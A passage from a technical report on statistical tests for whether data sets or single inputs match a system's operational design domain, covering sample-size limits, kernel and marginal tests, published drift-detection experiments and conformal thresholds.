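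In general, deciding whether data match a stated distribution or differ from it by at least *ε* takes about √*N*/*ε*² records, where *ε* is the sum of the absolute differences between the cell probabilities, or twice the total variation distance. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) describes this requirement as tight, meaning that some tests achieve it and none can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If the team has only a sample from the target distribution, the method in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) needs about the larger of *N*^(2/3)/*ε*^(4/3) and √*N*/*ε*² records from each distribution. The table ignores constant factors and uses ten bins per input and an *ε* of 0.2.

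| Inputs | Known target | Two samples (records in each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 7,900 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 million | 40 million |

These numbers are far below 50 billion, but they still grow exponentially. With *d* inputs there are 10ᵈ cells, and the requirement for a known target grows with the square root of that number, 10^(*d*/2), so every two extra inputs multiply it by ten. This is a worst case, and a target with most of its probability in a few cells can be much easier to test.

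Invalid combinations can also be much easier to detect than missing ones. Suppose half the cells are invalid, engineers have listed them, and a faulty simulator draws evenly from all the cells. Each record then has a 50% chance of being invalid, so ten records will include at least one invalid record more than 99.9% of the time, however many cells there are. A list does not help in the same way with missing combinations, because if nearly every cell is empty due to a small data set, an empty cell is not evidence that the data collection excluded it.

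### Continuous inputs

Continuous inputs have no natural cells. *Testing Identity of Multidimensional Histograms* (2018) points out that no test with a finite number of records works for every continuous distribution, since two distributions can differ at a scale finer than the gaps between records. A test therefore has to assume something about the density, usually that it is smooth, meaning that nearby points have similar densities.

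Even for smooth densities, the error of a kernel density estimate falls slowly as records are added when there are many inputs. If the density has two continuous derivatives and the kernel has width *h*, the squared bias is proportional to *h*⁴. The variance is proportional to 1/(*nhᵈ*), because the estimate at each point depends mainly on the records in a region of volume *hᵈ*. Balancing the two gives a width proportional to *n*^(−1/(4+*d*)) and a mean squared error proportional to *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)).

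Testing is easier than estimating the whole density, but it also gets harder with more inputs. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect in the worst case. They measured the difference as the square root of the integrated squared difference between the densities. With *m* records, it is proportional to

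*m*^(−2*s*/(4*s*+*d*)),

where *s* measures how smooth the densities are. The rate is the same for a known target and for two samples, with *m* then the size of the smaller sample. For *s* = 2, roughly the smoothness assumed for the kernel estimate, the following table shows how many times as many records it takes to halve each error.

| Inputs | Halving the typical error of a kernel estimate | Halving the smallest detectable difference |
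|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 23 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 128 | 23 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 128 |

For comparison, halving the error of a simple average takes four times as many records.

Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that the ordinary chi-squared test achieves this rate with about *m*^(2/(4*s*+*d*)) bins per input. With 10,000 records and *s* = 2, that is six bins per input for two inputs, four for five, and two for ten. This supports Rolke's advice to use a small grid, although two bins can only separate low altitudes from high ones. Engineers who don't know how smooth the densities are can run the test with several bin sizes and correct for the number of tests, which reduces power only slightly.

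The same paper illustrates the problem with records spread evenly over the ranges of all the inputs. Any given input is in the middle half of its range in half of the records. With 20 inputs, only about one record in a million has every input in the middle half. A sample of 10,000 records has a 99% chance of containing no such records, so no test can detect a difference confined to that region. Such a difference affects few hours of operation, but it matters if the ODD requires coverage of the region, which engineers might well regard as the most ordinary part of the ODD.

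Some earlier papers reported that tests could detect differences proportional to 1/√*m* in any number of dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that these results are for one fixed form of difference, with only its size shrinking as the sample grows. The results do not apply when a team has to guard against every form of difference at once.

### Fair comparisons between dimensions

Worst-case results do not show how popular tests perform on simple differences. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) examined a common belief that MMD and similar tests keep their power as inputs are added. They argued that earlier simulations were misleading because the difference between the distributions often grew with the number of inputs.

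For example, two distributions of independent normal inputs with standard deviation 1 can differ by 1 in the average of one input or in the average of every input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 in the first case, however many inputs there are. In the second it is *d*/2 for *d* inputs, so each new input makes the test easier. In one earlier experiment that shifted every input, power fell only slowly as inputs were added, while in another that shifted one input, it fell fast.

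Reddi and colleagues therefore kept the divergence constant, because it limits how well any test can distinguish two distributions. For tests of independence, they kept the mutual information constant, which is the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. Adding an input can never reduce the divergence between two distributions, so their four simulation setups represent the case where the new inputs add no evidence.

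| Difference to detect | Test |
|---|---|
| One normal input has its average shifted by 1 | MMD with a Gaussian kernel |
| One Laplace input, which has a sharper peak, has its average shifted by 1 | MMD with a Laplace kernel |
| One normal input has a variance of 4 instead of 1 | MMD with a Gaussian kernel |
| Four or eight off-diagonal covariances are not zero | Distance correlation, a test of independence |

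In all four setups, power fell as inputs were added, and in the MMD setups it fell for every kernel width. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between records. This width gave the highest power in the first setup, but much wider kernels did better in the second.

The researchers also calculated MMD² for these distributions. In the first setup, with the best kernel width, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. Their exact formula gives about 0.18 for one input, 0.033 for ten and 0.0036 for 100. If the kernel is too narrow, MMD² falls exponentially.

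As inputs are added, MMD² shrinks faster than its random noise, so the shift becomes harder to detect. Comparing only the averages of two samples of 50 records shows why. The shifted input contributes 1 to the squared distance between the averages however many inputs there are, but every input adds noise. The standard deviation of the total noise is 0.18 with ten inputs, 0.57 with 100 and 1.8 with 1,000.

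However, separate checks would easily detect the differences in the first three setups, because each affects the marginal distribution of one input. In the first setup, with 100 inputs and 50 records per sample, comparing averages one input at a time has about a 94% chance of finding the shift, even after correcting for 100 tests. These results therefore support running separate checks alongside a joint test. Only the fourth setup involves dependence between inputs, and it suggests that a relationship between a few inputs becomes harder to find among many unrelated ones.

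### When all distances are nearly equal

With very many inputs, energy distance and MMD can lose nearly all their ability to detect dependence, because records become almost equally far apart. For *d* independent standard normal inputs, the squared distance between two records has mean 2*d* and standard deviation √(8*d*). The standard deviation is 45% of the mean with ten inputs, but only 6% with 500.

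Energy distance uses the square root of the squared distance, which is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. The distance therefore behaves like a sum of squared differences on the separate inputs. The average of that sum depends only on the mean and variance of each input's marginal distribution. The Gaussian kernel is also almost a straight line over this range when its width grows with the typical distance.

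Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, proved that permutation tests with energy distance or MMD mainly detect differences in marginal means and variances under these conditions. If the marginals match and only the dependence between inputs differs, the power does not approach 100% as inputs are added. It is no higher than the false-alarm rate if the sample sizes also grow, but much more slowly than the number of inputs.

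City-block distance has an advantage here because it responds to any difference between marginal distributions, including a difference in shape, although it cannot detect dependence even with two inputs. In Zhu and Shao's simulations with 500 inputs and samples of 70 and 30 records, some inputs had the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, and only the city-block version detected the difference.

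The theory assumes that most inputs depend on each other only weakly and that there are far more inputs than records. These conditions fit raw images or long sensor recordings better than an ODD with ten parameters and thousands of records, where energy distance and MMD still carry some information about dependence. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a related problem in high dimensions, where a distance-correlation test has no useful power against nonlinear dependence between uncorrelated inputs. In one example in *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), every input's distribution differed but the means and variances matched, and one new test detected a difference at close to its false-alarm rate.

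A simulation in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* tested whether kernels can detect exclusive-or dependence as inputs are added. The two distributions occupy alternate corners of a cube, in a checkerboard pattern. With three inputs, one distribution corresponds to the warning light that works properly and the other to the one that comes on when the generators agree. The simulation used 100 records per sample and 50 kernels. The kernels closest to a comparison of averages lost power first, and by 16 inputs no kernel could detect the difference.

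The final failure probably came from having too few records for a general test, not from the kernels. With 16 inputs, each distribution has 32,768 corners, so 100 records rarely include the same corner twice. An engineer who knew the rule for the warning light could detect the difference from a single record.

### Computing time

Adding inputs makes each distance only slightly slower to compute, but the extra records require much more time and memory. Liu and Gandy (2026) state in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that the computation needed for MMD is proportional to the square of the total number of records. At eight bytes per distance, storing all the distances takes about 1.6 gigabytes for two samples of 10,000 records each and about 16 terabytes for two samples of a million each.

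Shuffling the records for a permutation test changes only which distances are within a sample and which are between samples, so the computer can calculate the distances once and reuse them. Even so, 999 shuffles of two samples of 10,000 records each involve about 200 billion additions.

Like the Nyström method, calculating MMD² within blocks of records and averaging the results saves time. Splitting two samples of 10,000 into 100 blocks, with 100 records from each sample per block, reduces the number of pairs from 200 million to two million. But when the distributions match, the random variation in the result is about ten times as large, so the test can miss differences that the full version would detect. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) studies this tradeoff between power and speed. The chi-squared test doesn't need this shortcut, since it only has to count each record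 once and store the occupied cells.

### When a sample is too large

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a team has two million records and divides one input into 100 bins, each expected to hold 1% of them. The true share is 1.01% in half the bins and 0.99% in the other half. The total variation distance is only 0.005, and Cohen's *w*, a standard effect size, is 0.01. Cohen's *w* is the square root of the sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share)² / expected share.

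If the data matched the target, the chi-squared statistic would average 99, one less than the number of bins. The mismatch adds the number of records multiplied by *w*², or 2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200. The statistic therefore averages 299, with a standard deviation of about 32. The 5% threshold is about 123, so the test almost always rejects the data. With 20,000 records, the statistic would average 101, and the test would rarely detect the same mismatch.

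No real data set matches its target perfectly, so a large enough sample will almost always fail the test, as Stefani and colleagues found with flight data. A data set can also be too large for separate tests and too small for a joint one. With the two million records above, a test of one input rejects a trivial error, but a joint test of ten inputs with ten bins each would have only one record for every 5,000 cells.

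### Equivalence tests

Failing to reject the data does not prove a match, since the test may lack power. Collecting less data reduces power and so makes an ordinary test easier to pass, which is the wrong incentive for a safety check.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as a stated tolerance unless the data provide evidence that it is smaller, so a team with too few records fails to show equivalence.

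In the earlier example, 30% of wet hours are snowy in the target and 31% in the data. If the tolerance is two percentage points, the true share must be between 28% and 32%. The simplest method is to check whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within this range, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%.

| Records | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
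|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.6% to 33.4% | Does not reject the data | Does not show equivalence |
| 100,000 | 30.8% to 31.2% | Rejects the data | Shows equivalence |

Liu and Gandy extend this idea to joint distributions, with a tolerance on MMD. The true MMD cannot exceed the observed MMD plus the distance of each sample from the distribution it came from. They estimate those two distances by bootstrapping (resampling the records many times) and declare the distributions equivalent if the observed MMD plus a margin for both distances is below the tolerance.

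The researchers compared the bootstrap method with a faster one that assumes the MMD estimate follows a normal distribution. One experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The target contained only ones, and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with threes. The faster method wrongly declared equivalence too often, while the bootstrap method controlled this error.

Choosing the tolerance is the difficult part. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest tolerance that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80%, when the distributions match. This is convenient for research but unsuitable for safety, because a team with fewer records would get a looser tolerance. Engineers should instead base the tolerance on how much a mismatch could change the system's failure rate, and set it before they see the data.

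A fixed tolerance on MMD can also become looser as inputs are added. In the first setup of Reddi and colleagues, shifting one input by one standard deviation gives an MMD of about 0.18 with ten inputs and 0.06 with 100. A tolerance of 0.1 would rule out the shift with ten inputs but allow it with 100.

Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. Suppose there are ten inputs with ten bins each, giving ten billion cells, and a test on 10,000 records may accept data that miss a random half of the cells at most 5% of the time. Even with half the cells missing, only about 1% of 10,000-record samples contain a repeated cell, so they are almost indistinguishable from samples drawn from all the cells. The test can therefore accept perfectly matched data at most about 5.5% of the time. An MMD test can have much higher power with 10,000 records only because its tolerance allows gaps this fine.

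### Assumptions that make testing easier

The exponential requirements apply when almost any difference is possible. A team can reduce them by assuming some structure, but the test may then miss differences that violate the assumption.

#### Low intrinsic dimension

Inputs may vary in fewer independent ways than there are inputs. For example, the pressure and temperature of dry air determine its density, so these three inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) shows that the number of records a kernel test needs can depend on the dimension of such a surface rather than the number of inputs. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a similar result for the chi-squared test.

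However, their result assumes that both distributions lie on the same surface, and they leave the case of different surfaces open. This seriously limits the result's use for finding invalid combinations. If a faulty sensor reports an air density that doesn't fit the pressure and temperature, its records lie off the surface, and if they are only slightly off it, they may stay in the same cell. Engineers who know the physical law should check each record against it directly.

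#### Known graph structure

If a Bayesian network describes the inputs, a team can test a few small tables instead of one enormous one. Knowing the network's arrows in advance helps. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) proves that if the arrows are unknown, the number of records needed must grow in proportion to the number of yes-or-no inputs, even when each input has at most one parent. This is still far slower than exponential growth, and under some further conditions on the target, the number of records needed grows even more slowly.

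This reduction requires the network to describe both the target and the data being tested. A faulty simulator may create a dependence that the network has no arrow for. For instance, a network that allows each input only one parent cannot represent the rule for the generators and warning light. Testing every pair of inputs also misses that rule, but it is practical. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, and with ten bins per input, the same 500 records give each pair an average of five per cell.

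#### Learned kernels and projections

A team can use part of the data to learn a kernel that separates the two samples well, then run the test on the rest. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) similarly learns projections, then compares the projected samples by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

This helps if the difference follows a pattern that the model can learn from the available records. But it leaves fewer records for the test itself, and the test may miss a difference that the model did not learn. Learning also can't overcome the limit from the repeated cells. If the data miss a random half of the combinations, the model can't infer from the training records which other cells are missing.

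#### Dimension reduction

A team can also combine many inputs into a few before testing. Principal component analysis, a common method, computes weighted sums of the inputs and keeps the sums that vary most. This means treating sums that vary little as unimportant, but a strong physical relationship between inputs produces such a sum.

For the two altimeters with a correlation of 0.95, for example, keeping only the sum of their standardised readings preserves 97.5% of the total variance. But if the standardised readings are 2 and −2, the sum is 0, which is its average value, so this nearly impossible pair looks ordinary after the reduction.

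## Controlled experiments on separate and joint tests

In a controlled experiment, researchers change a data set themselves, so they know whether a test should raise an alarm. Several such experiments are relevant to choosing between separate and joint tests, and their results seem to conflict. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed and which numbers they ran the tests on.

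### The Bonferroni correction

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a change. Ten independent tests have a 40% chance of reporting at least one, and 784 such tests, one for each pixel of a small image, are almost certain to.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 784 tests, a team rejects the data only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the inputs depend on each other.

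The correction reduces power less than the tiny threshold suggests. When the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of 1,000 records, a gap of 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. After correction for 784 tests, the gap has to be 0.102. A gap of 0.061 would therefore need about 2.8 times as many records to be significant after correction.

If every marginal matches, however, the chance of an alarm stays at or below 5% no matter how many records the team has.

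### Failing Loudly

The best-known evidence for separate tests comes from image data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and counted how often each test detected the change. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of ten kinds of object, with 3,072 values per image.

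The researchers made ten kinds of change:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotating, moving and zooming the images, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which nudge each pixel in the direction that most confuses a classifier
- removing some or all images of one class
- two combinations of changed images and changed classes

The experiments varied the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of altered images available to the test (from 10 to 10,000). Each combination was repeated on five random splits of the data.

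Each test ran on the raw pixels and on several shorter descriptions of the image. One was the ten probabilities that a trained classifier gives to the ten classes. Others came from an autoencoder, a network that here compresses each image into 32 numbers. The separate tests were Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction, and the joint test was MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives the share of changes detected.

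| Description of the image | Separate tests, 100 images | Kernel test, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | Kernel test, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 28% | 54% | 55% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 38% | 54% | 55% |
| 32 random projections | 27% | 31% | 55% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 43% | 56% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 38% | 55% | 59% |
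| Classifier probabilities | 47% | 35% | 70% | 50% |

Separate and joint tests performed similarly on most descriptions, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the correction for running many separate tests is so strict. The best result at 1,000 images came from separate tests on the classifier's probabilities. These tests also required little enough computation to run on 10,000 images, where they detected 79% of the changes, while the researchers stopped the kernel test at 1,000. A classifier trained to tell original images from altered ones detected only 21% of the changes with 100 images and 51% with 1,000.

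The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's original, unaltered training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier, but it shows that separate tests can reject a split assumed to be random.

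### Why separate tests did well on images

All ten changes alter the marginals. Noise spreads out the values of every pixel. Rotating or moving a digit puts ink where there was none. Removing zeros makes ink in the middle of the image more common, because the middle of a zero is blank. Adversarial changes alter the marginals only slightly.

A fair test of dependence would have shuffled each pixel's values across images, independently of the other pixels. Every marginal would stay the same, but the digits would become unrecognizable. Separate tests on the raw pixels would then detect no difference, however many images were used.

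The averages also hide differences between the changes. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated the experiment and matched the published detection rates to within three to five percentage points on average. When every image had noise, separate tests on raw pixels typically detected it from 50 images, whereas the kernel test needed 1,000. When a class was missing or rarer, the kernel test did better. With 1,000 images, it detected 60% of these cases on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, against at most 27% and 13% for separate tests on pixels or projections. (Each of these percentages rests on only 15 comparisons.)

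This pattern makes sense because noise changes every pixel's marginal distribution, so a test of any single pixel could detect it. Removing one of the ten digits eliminates a whole pattern of ink but changes each pixel's marginal only a little.

Each of the classifier's probabilities, by contrast, depends on the whole image. Shuffling the pixels as described above would sharply change the probability that an image is a zero, even though every pixel's marginal distribution would stay the same. Testing that probability separately therefore tests one aspect of the pixels' joint distribution. Engineers who test altitude, temperature and speed one at a time do not test the joint distribution of those inputs, because none of them contains information about how the others combine.

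Engineers could compute such a feature themselves. For the two generators and the warning light, it could be a single number indicating whether the light is consistent with the generators. Its marginal distribution would change completely if the light began to follow the opposite rule. But the feature has to capture the right relationship, because a network trained only to recognise whether the light is on would give the same distribution of outputs before and after the change.

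Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct changes that a shorter description hides, but they expect such changes to be very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the test. That may be true of photographs. However, a simulator that draws each input separately produces the wrong dependence between them even if no one intends it.

Later work confirms how much the choice of features matters. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) kept the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and changed only the features. For each image, they measured how far a network's internal activity was from the average for each class. With these features, the tests had more power than with the classifier's probabilities on a variety of image collections, often by a wide margin.

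### Beyond Marginal Monitoring

Pullu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which separate tests failed. They used 20 artificial data streams generated by five procedures, called SEA, SINE, STAGGER, MIXED and Random Tree. Each record has a few inputs and a class label. The distribution of the inputs never changes, but the rule linking them to the label changes three times in each stream.

The researchers compared the first half of each stream with the second. Every test detected either all the streams in a family or none.

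| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and projection tests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of each column | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Categorical marginal tests, such as chi-squared | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 100% for the categorical tests on Random Tree is an artifact of the program that generates these streams, which also rescales the label column at each change and so changes its marginal distribution.

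It is tempting to read this table as proof that joint tests find bad combinations of inputs, but the change here lies between the inputs and the label. Maia Polo and colleagues give a formula that separates the two:

divergence of inputs and labels together = divergence of the inputs + average divergence of the labels given the inputs.

In these streams the first term on the right is zero, so even a joint test would have found nothing if it used only the inputs. The kernel and projection tests succeeded because the researchers included the label as an extra column.

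The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests also covered the label column. Since the inputs' marginal distributions did not change, these tests could detect the change only if the label's marginal distribution changed. They would miss a rule change that reversed which inputs got which label without changing how often each label occurred, for example if a system labeled the cold half of all hours slippery at first and the warm half later.

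Pullu and colleagues limit their claims because the label's marginal may have helped the joint tests too, even on SINE and MIXED. They did not run the versions of the experiment that would settle this, such as one with shuffled labels. The zeros in the second row suggest that the label's marginal barely changed in those two families, but this isn't certain because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak on a column with only two values.

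Mathematically, a label is just another column, so separate tests also miss changes in the dependence between inputs. The power of the joint tests carries over less well, because in these streams a rule ties the label closely to the inputs, and the change rewrites that rule. A small error in how altitude and temperature vary together would be much harder to detect. Power also depended on the amount of data. When the researchers compared neighboring windows of 5,000 records instead of half-streams, the kernel test still found every change in SEA, MIXED and Random Tree, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on random projections had only partial success, in two families.

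Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) found that when only the correlation between inputs changed, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of each input did little better than chance at detecting the change, while kernel tests detected it more reliably.

### False alarms on operational data

Pullu and colleagues also worked with 137.5 million records from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The inputs are real, but the table has no usable outcome, so the researchers invented a label and changed its rule partway through. At first, a record is positive if a group of products has images similar to those of a given product, which is true of 22% of records. The rule then shifts towards similarity in text, which is true of 45%. The label's marginal distribution therefore changes along with the rule.

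They divided the records into 50 blocks and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. The results below are averages over eight versions of the change, four strong and four weak.

| Test | Changed blocks flagged | Unchanged blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of each column | 100% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on random projections | 100% | 100% |
| Exact kernel test | 100% | 98.4% |
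| Approximate kernel test | 40.2% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages over random projections | 48.2% | 10.0% |

The first three tests are useless here because they raise an alarm almost everywhere. The researchers attribute the separate tests' alarms to two columns of identification numbers. The reference sample and the blocks came from different parts of the data, so these numbers always differed, with a gap of about 0.20, compared with only 0.06 for the real change in the label. Drawing both samples in the same way or leaving out the identifiers might have fixed this, but the researchers tried neither.

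The exact kernel test also failed, so the result doesn't clearly favor joint tests. The approximate kernel test, which replaces the kernel with a few hundred random wave functions, had another advantage because the researchers set its threshold using 29 unchanged blocks from the same data. The other tests kept their default thresholds. Calibration matters a great deal here, since the sliced Wasserstein distance with its default threshold raised false alarms at least half the time on 60 pairs of unaltered image samples.

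The approximate kernel test flagged 80.4% of the blocks with strong changes and none of those with weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. Each version ran only once, so the percentages are rough.

The approximate kernel test had one recurring false alarm, which was probably justified. In the block that triggered it, the groups of products were 19% larger than in the reference sample and their similarity scores were 11 to 13% lower. This difference was already in the data, since real blocks can differ from the reference sample even when no artificial change has been added.

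### SafeML and the number of operational samples

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, monitors a classifier by comparing recent inputs with the training data. Engineers first store the training distribution of each input variable for each class. During operation, the monitor groups a batch of inputs by the class the model assigns and measures how far each variable's distribution has moved, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance or one of several others. If the distance is small, the system accepts the model's output. If it is slightly too large, the monitor requests more data, and if it is far too large, the system can hand over to a person.

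Grouping by class captures a little of the dependence between inputs, because a change in how they combine may change the class the model assigns. But SafeML still compares inputs one at a time within each class.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, calculated how many operational samples such a monitor needs for its test to have enough power to detect a difference between two averages. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides it by the standard deviation. In a driving simulator with safe, moderate and dangerous drivers, the largest number of samples needed was 91. They multiplied this by 1.3 for safety and chose batches of 120 frames, which take four seconds to collect.

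This number has two problems as a guide for a representativeness check. Consecutive frames, like consecutive readings from a flight, are not independent, so 120 of them contain much less information than 120 separate samples. The calculation also uses only averages. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/*d*², which is infinite if the averages match and only the dependence between inputs differs.

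The monitor's distances tracked the model's errors. For one classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified points and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. To set the alarm threshold, Farhad and colleagues compared batches in which every frame was wrong with batches in which 80% were right, which are easy to tell apart. They found workable thresholds for most distance measures with moderate drivers, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse with dangerous drivers.

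They also tested SafeML on photographs of traffic signs, after leaving out one class of sign so that the network would make more mistakes. They used features from the network's last layer instead of raw pixels, so each feature already combined information from the whole image. With enough images, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists setting thresholds as a challenge.

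### Changing only the dependence

Two simulation studies from autumn 2026 changed only the copula between inputs, so tests of each input separately had nothing to detect. The studies also show that joint methods differ widely from each other.

*Detecting Copula Structural Changes* (2026) introduces tests for changes in a copula over time. With 200 records and abrupt changes, the new tests had power above 85%, while three existing methods stayed below 60%. When the strength of the dependence changed gradually, the existing methods raised alarms barely more often than they would with no change.

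In a harder experiment, *DOMIC* (2026) changed the shape of the copula but not Kendall's τ, which measures the overall strength of the dependence. The detection rates at τ = 0.5 are below.

| Method | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison of the two copulas | 34% |
| Kernel measure of dependence (HSIC) | 1.6% |
| The study's own measure, DOMI | 0.8% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.4% |

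Rank correlation measures the overall strength of dependence, which hardly changes here, so its failure is expected. DOMI responds to the shape, but its expected change was only 0.013, while random variation between two segments of 300 records had a standard deviation of 0.035. Using a kernel a quarter as wide raised its detection rate to 19%. Even the direct comparison missed two thirds of the changes at this strength, and it detected only 9% at a τ of 0.3.

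Copulas with the same τ can differ greatly in their tails, and so in how often extreme values occur together. A joint test that works well on changes in correlation may therefore be nearly useless to a team that worries about changes in these joint extremes.

### What decides the winner

Maia Polo and colleagues found that Kolmogorov–Smirnov, MMD and classifier tests had similar power to detect a shift in the average of one normally distributed input. Comparisons of monitoring tools often use such shifts. For example, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares five detectors on income data by adding 5 to 20 years to people's ages, a change that a test of age alone is well suited to detect.

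In the other designs, the result depends on where the change is and whether the test's inputs and settings let it respond.

| Design | Best performer | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on raw pixels | Separate tests | Every marginal changes, and the kernel test has to handle hundreds of inputs at once |
| A class of image removed, raw pixels | Kernel test | Each marginal changes only slightly, but a whole pattern disappears |
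| All image changes, classifier probabilities | Separate tests | Each probability already combines all the pixels |
| SINE and MIXED streams | Kernel and projection tests | The change is in the pairing of inputs and labels |
| Trendyol records | Approximate kernel test | Its threshold came from unchanged blocks of the same data |
| Copula shape at a fixed τ | Direct comparison of copulas | The other methods respond weakly to shape or are too noisy |

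The results of *Failing Loudly* and *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* are therefore compatible. Separate tests are competitive with joint tests when a change alters the marginal distributions of the variables tested, but they miss changes that leave those marginals intact. Neither experiment includes physical inputs, such as altitude and temperature, with the right marginals but the wrong dependence, which is the case that matters most for an operational design domain.

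A team can use both approaches by giving half of the 5% level to the separate tests and half to a joint test. The overall false-alarm rate then cannot exceed 5%. With ten inputs, the gap at which each Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects rises by only about 6%.

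## Experiments on recognising a single invalid input

During operation, a system often has to decide whether to trust one input vector before the next one arrives. Tests that compare whole data sets can detect a small mismatch by averaging over many records, which isn't possible with a single record. A single record can still be enough to show that a combination is invalid, because snow at 25 °C is wrong regardless of the other records.

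The two tasks also detect different faults. If hours below freezing make up 40% of a data set instead of 21%, every record may still be valid, and a check of single inputs would then accept them all.

### Acceptance rules

The most direct rule is an explicit constraint, such as the limit on the total power that five devices can draw from a shared supply. A correct constraint needs no training data and rejects a valid input only because of measurement error. But it catches only the invalid combinations that someone thought to write down, so engineers also use rules based on the training data.

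One such rule accepts an input if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training records. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats a model as probably interpolating inside the hull and as extrapolating outside it. For two altimeters that nearly always agree, the hull is a narrow strip that excludes a record in which one reads high and the other low.

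The hull works less well when inputs follow a curve. In the standard atmosphere, air pressure is 1,013 hPa at sea level, 505 hPa at 5,500 metres and 226 hPa at 11,000 metres. A straight line between the first and last of these points passes through 620 hPa at 5,500 metres. A reading of 600 hPa at that altitude therefore lies inside the hull, although it is 95 hPa too high.

Nearest-neighbour distance can catch this error. After the variables are put on comparable scales, the new input is scored by its distance to, for example, the fifth-closest training record. A single limit on this distance is too strict where valid records are sparse and too lenient where they are dense. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a record with the density around its neighbours.

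A density threshold rejects inputs at which a joint distribution fitted to the training data has low density. If the fitted distribution is normal, this is equivalent to a limit on Mahalanobis distance.

### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

Most of these rules produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is too high. Conformal p-values set the limit using held-out valid records, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution:

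1. Fit the scoring rule to the training records.
2. Calculate the scores of *n* other valid records, called the calibration set.
3. Calculate the score of the new input.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1).
5. Reject the input if *p* is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate.

Suppose six of 999 calibration records score at least as high as the new input. Then *p* is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, and a team that tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1% rejects the input.

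This works because a valid new input is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the two conditions for this: the calibration records and the new input must be exchangeable, and the scoring rule must not depend on the calibration records. Scoring the calibration records by nearest-neighbour distance would break the second condition if they were also stored as neighbours, because each record would be its own nearest neighbour.

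A 1% false-alarm rate can still be too high, because at one input per second it means 36 false alarms per hour. Reducing that to one every ten hours requires a limit of 1/36,000, and because *p* is never below 1/(*n* + 1), the team needs at least 35,999 calibration records.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. For 95% of sets of 999 records, the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops p-values that account for this variation, and an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once.

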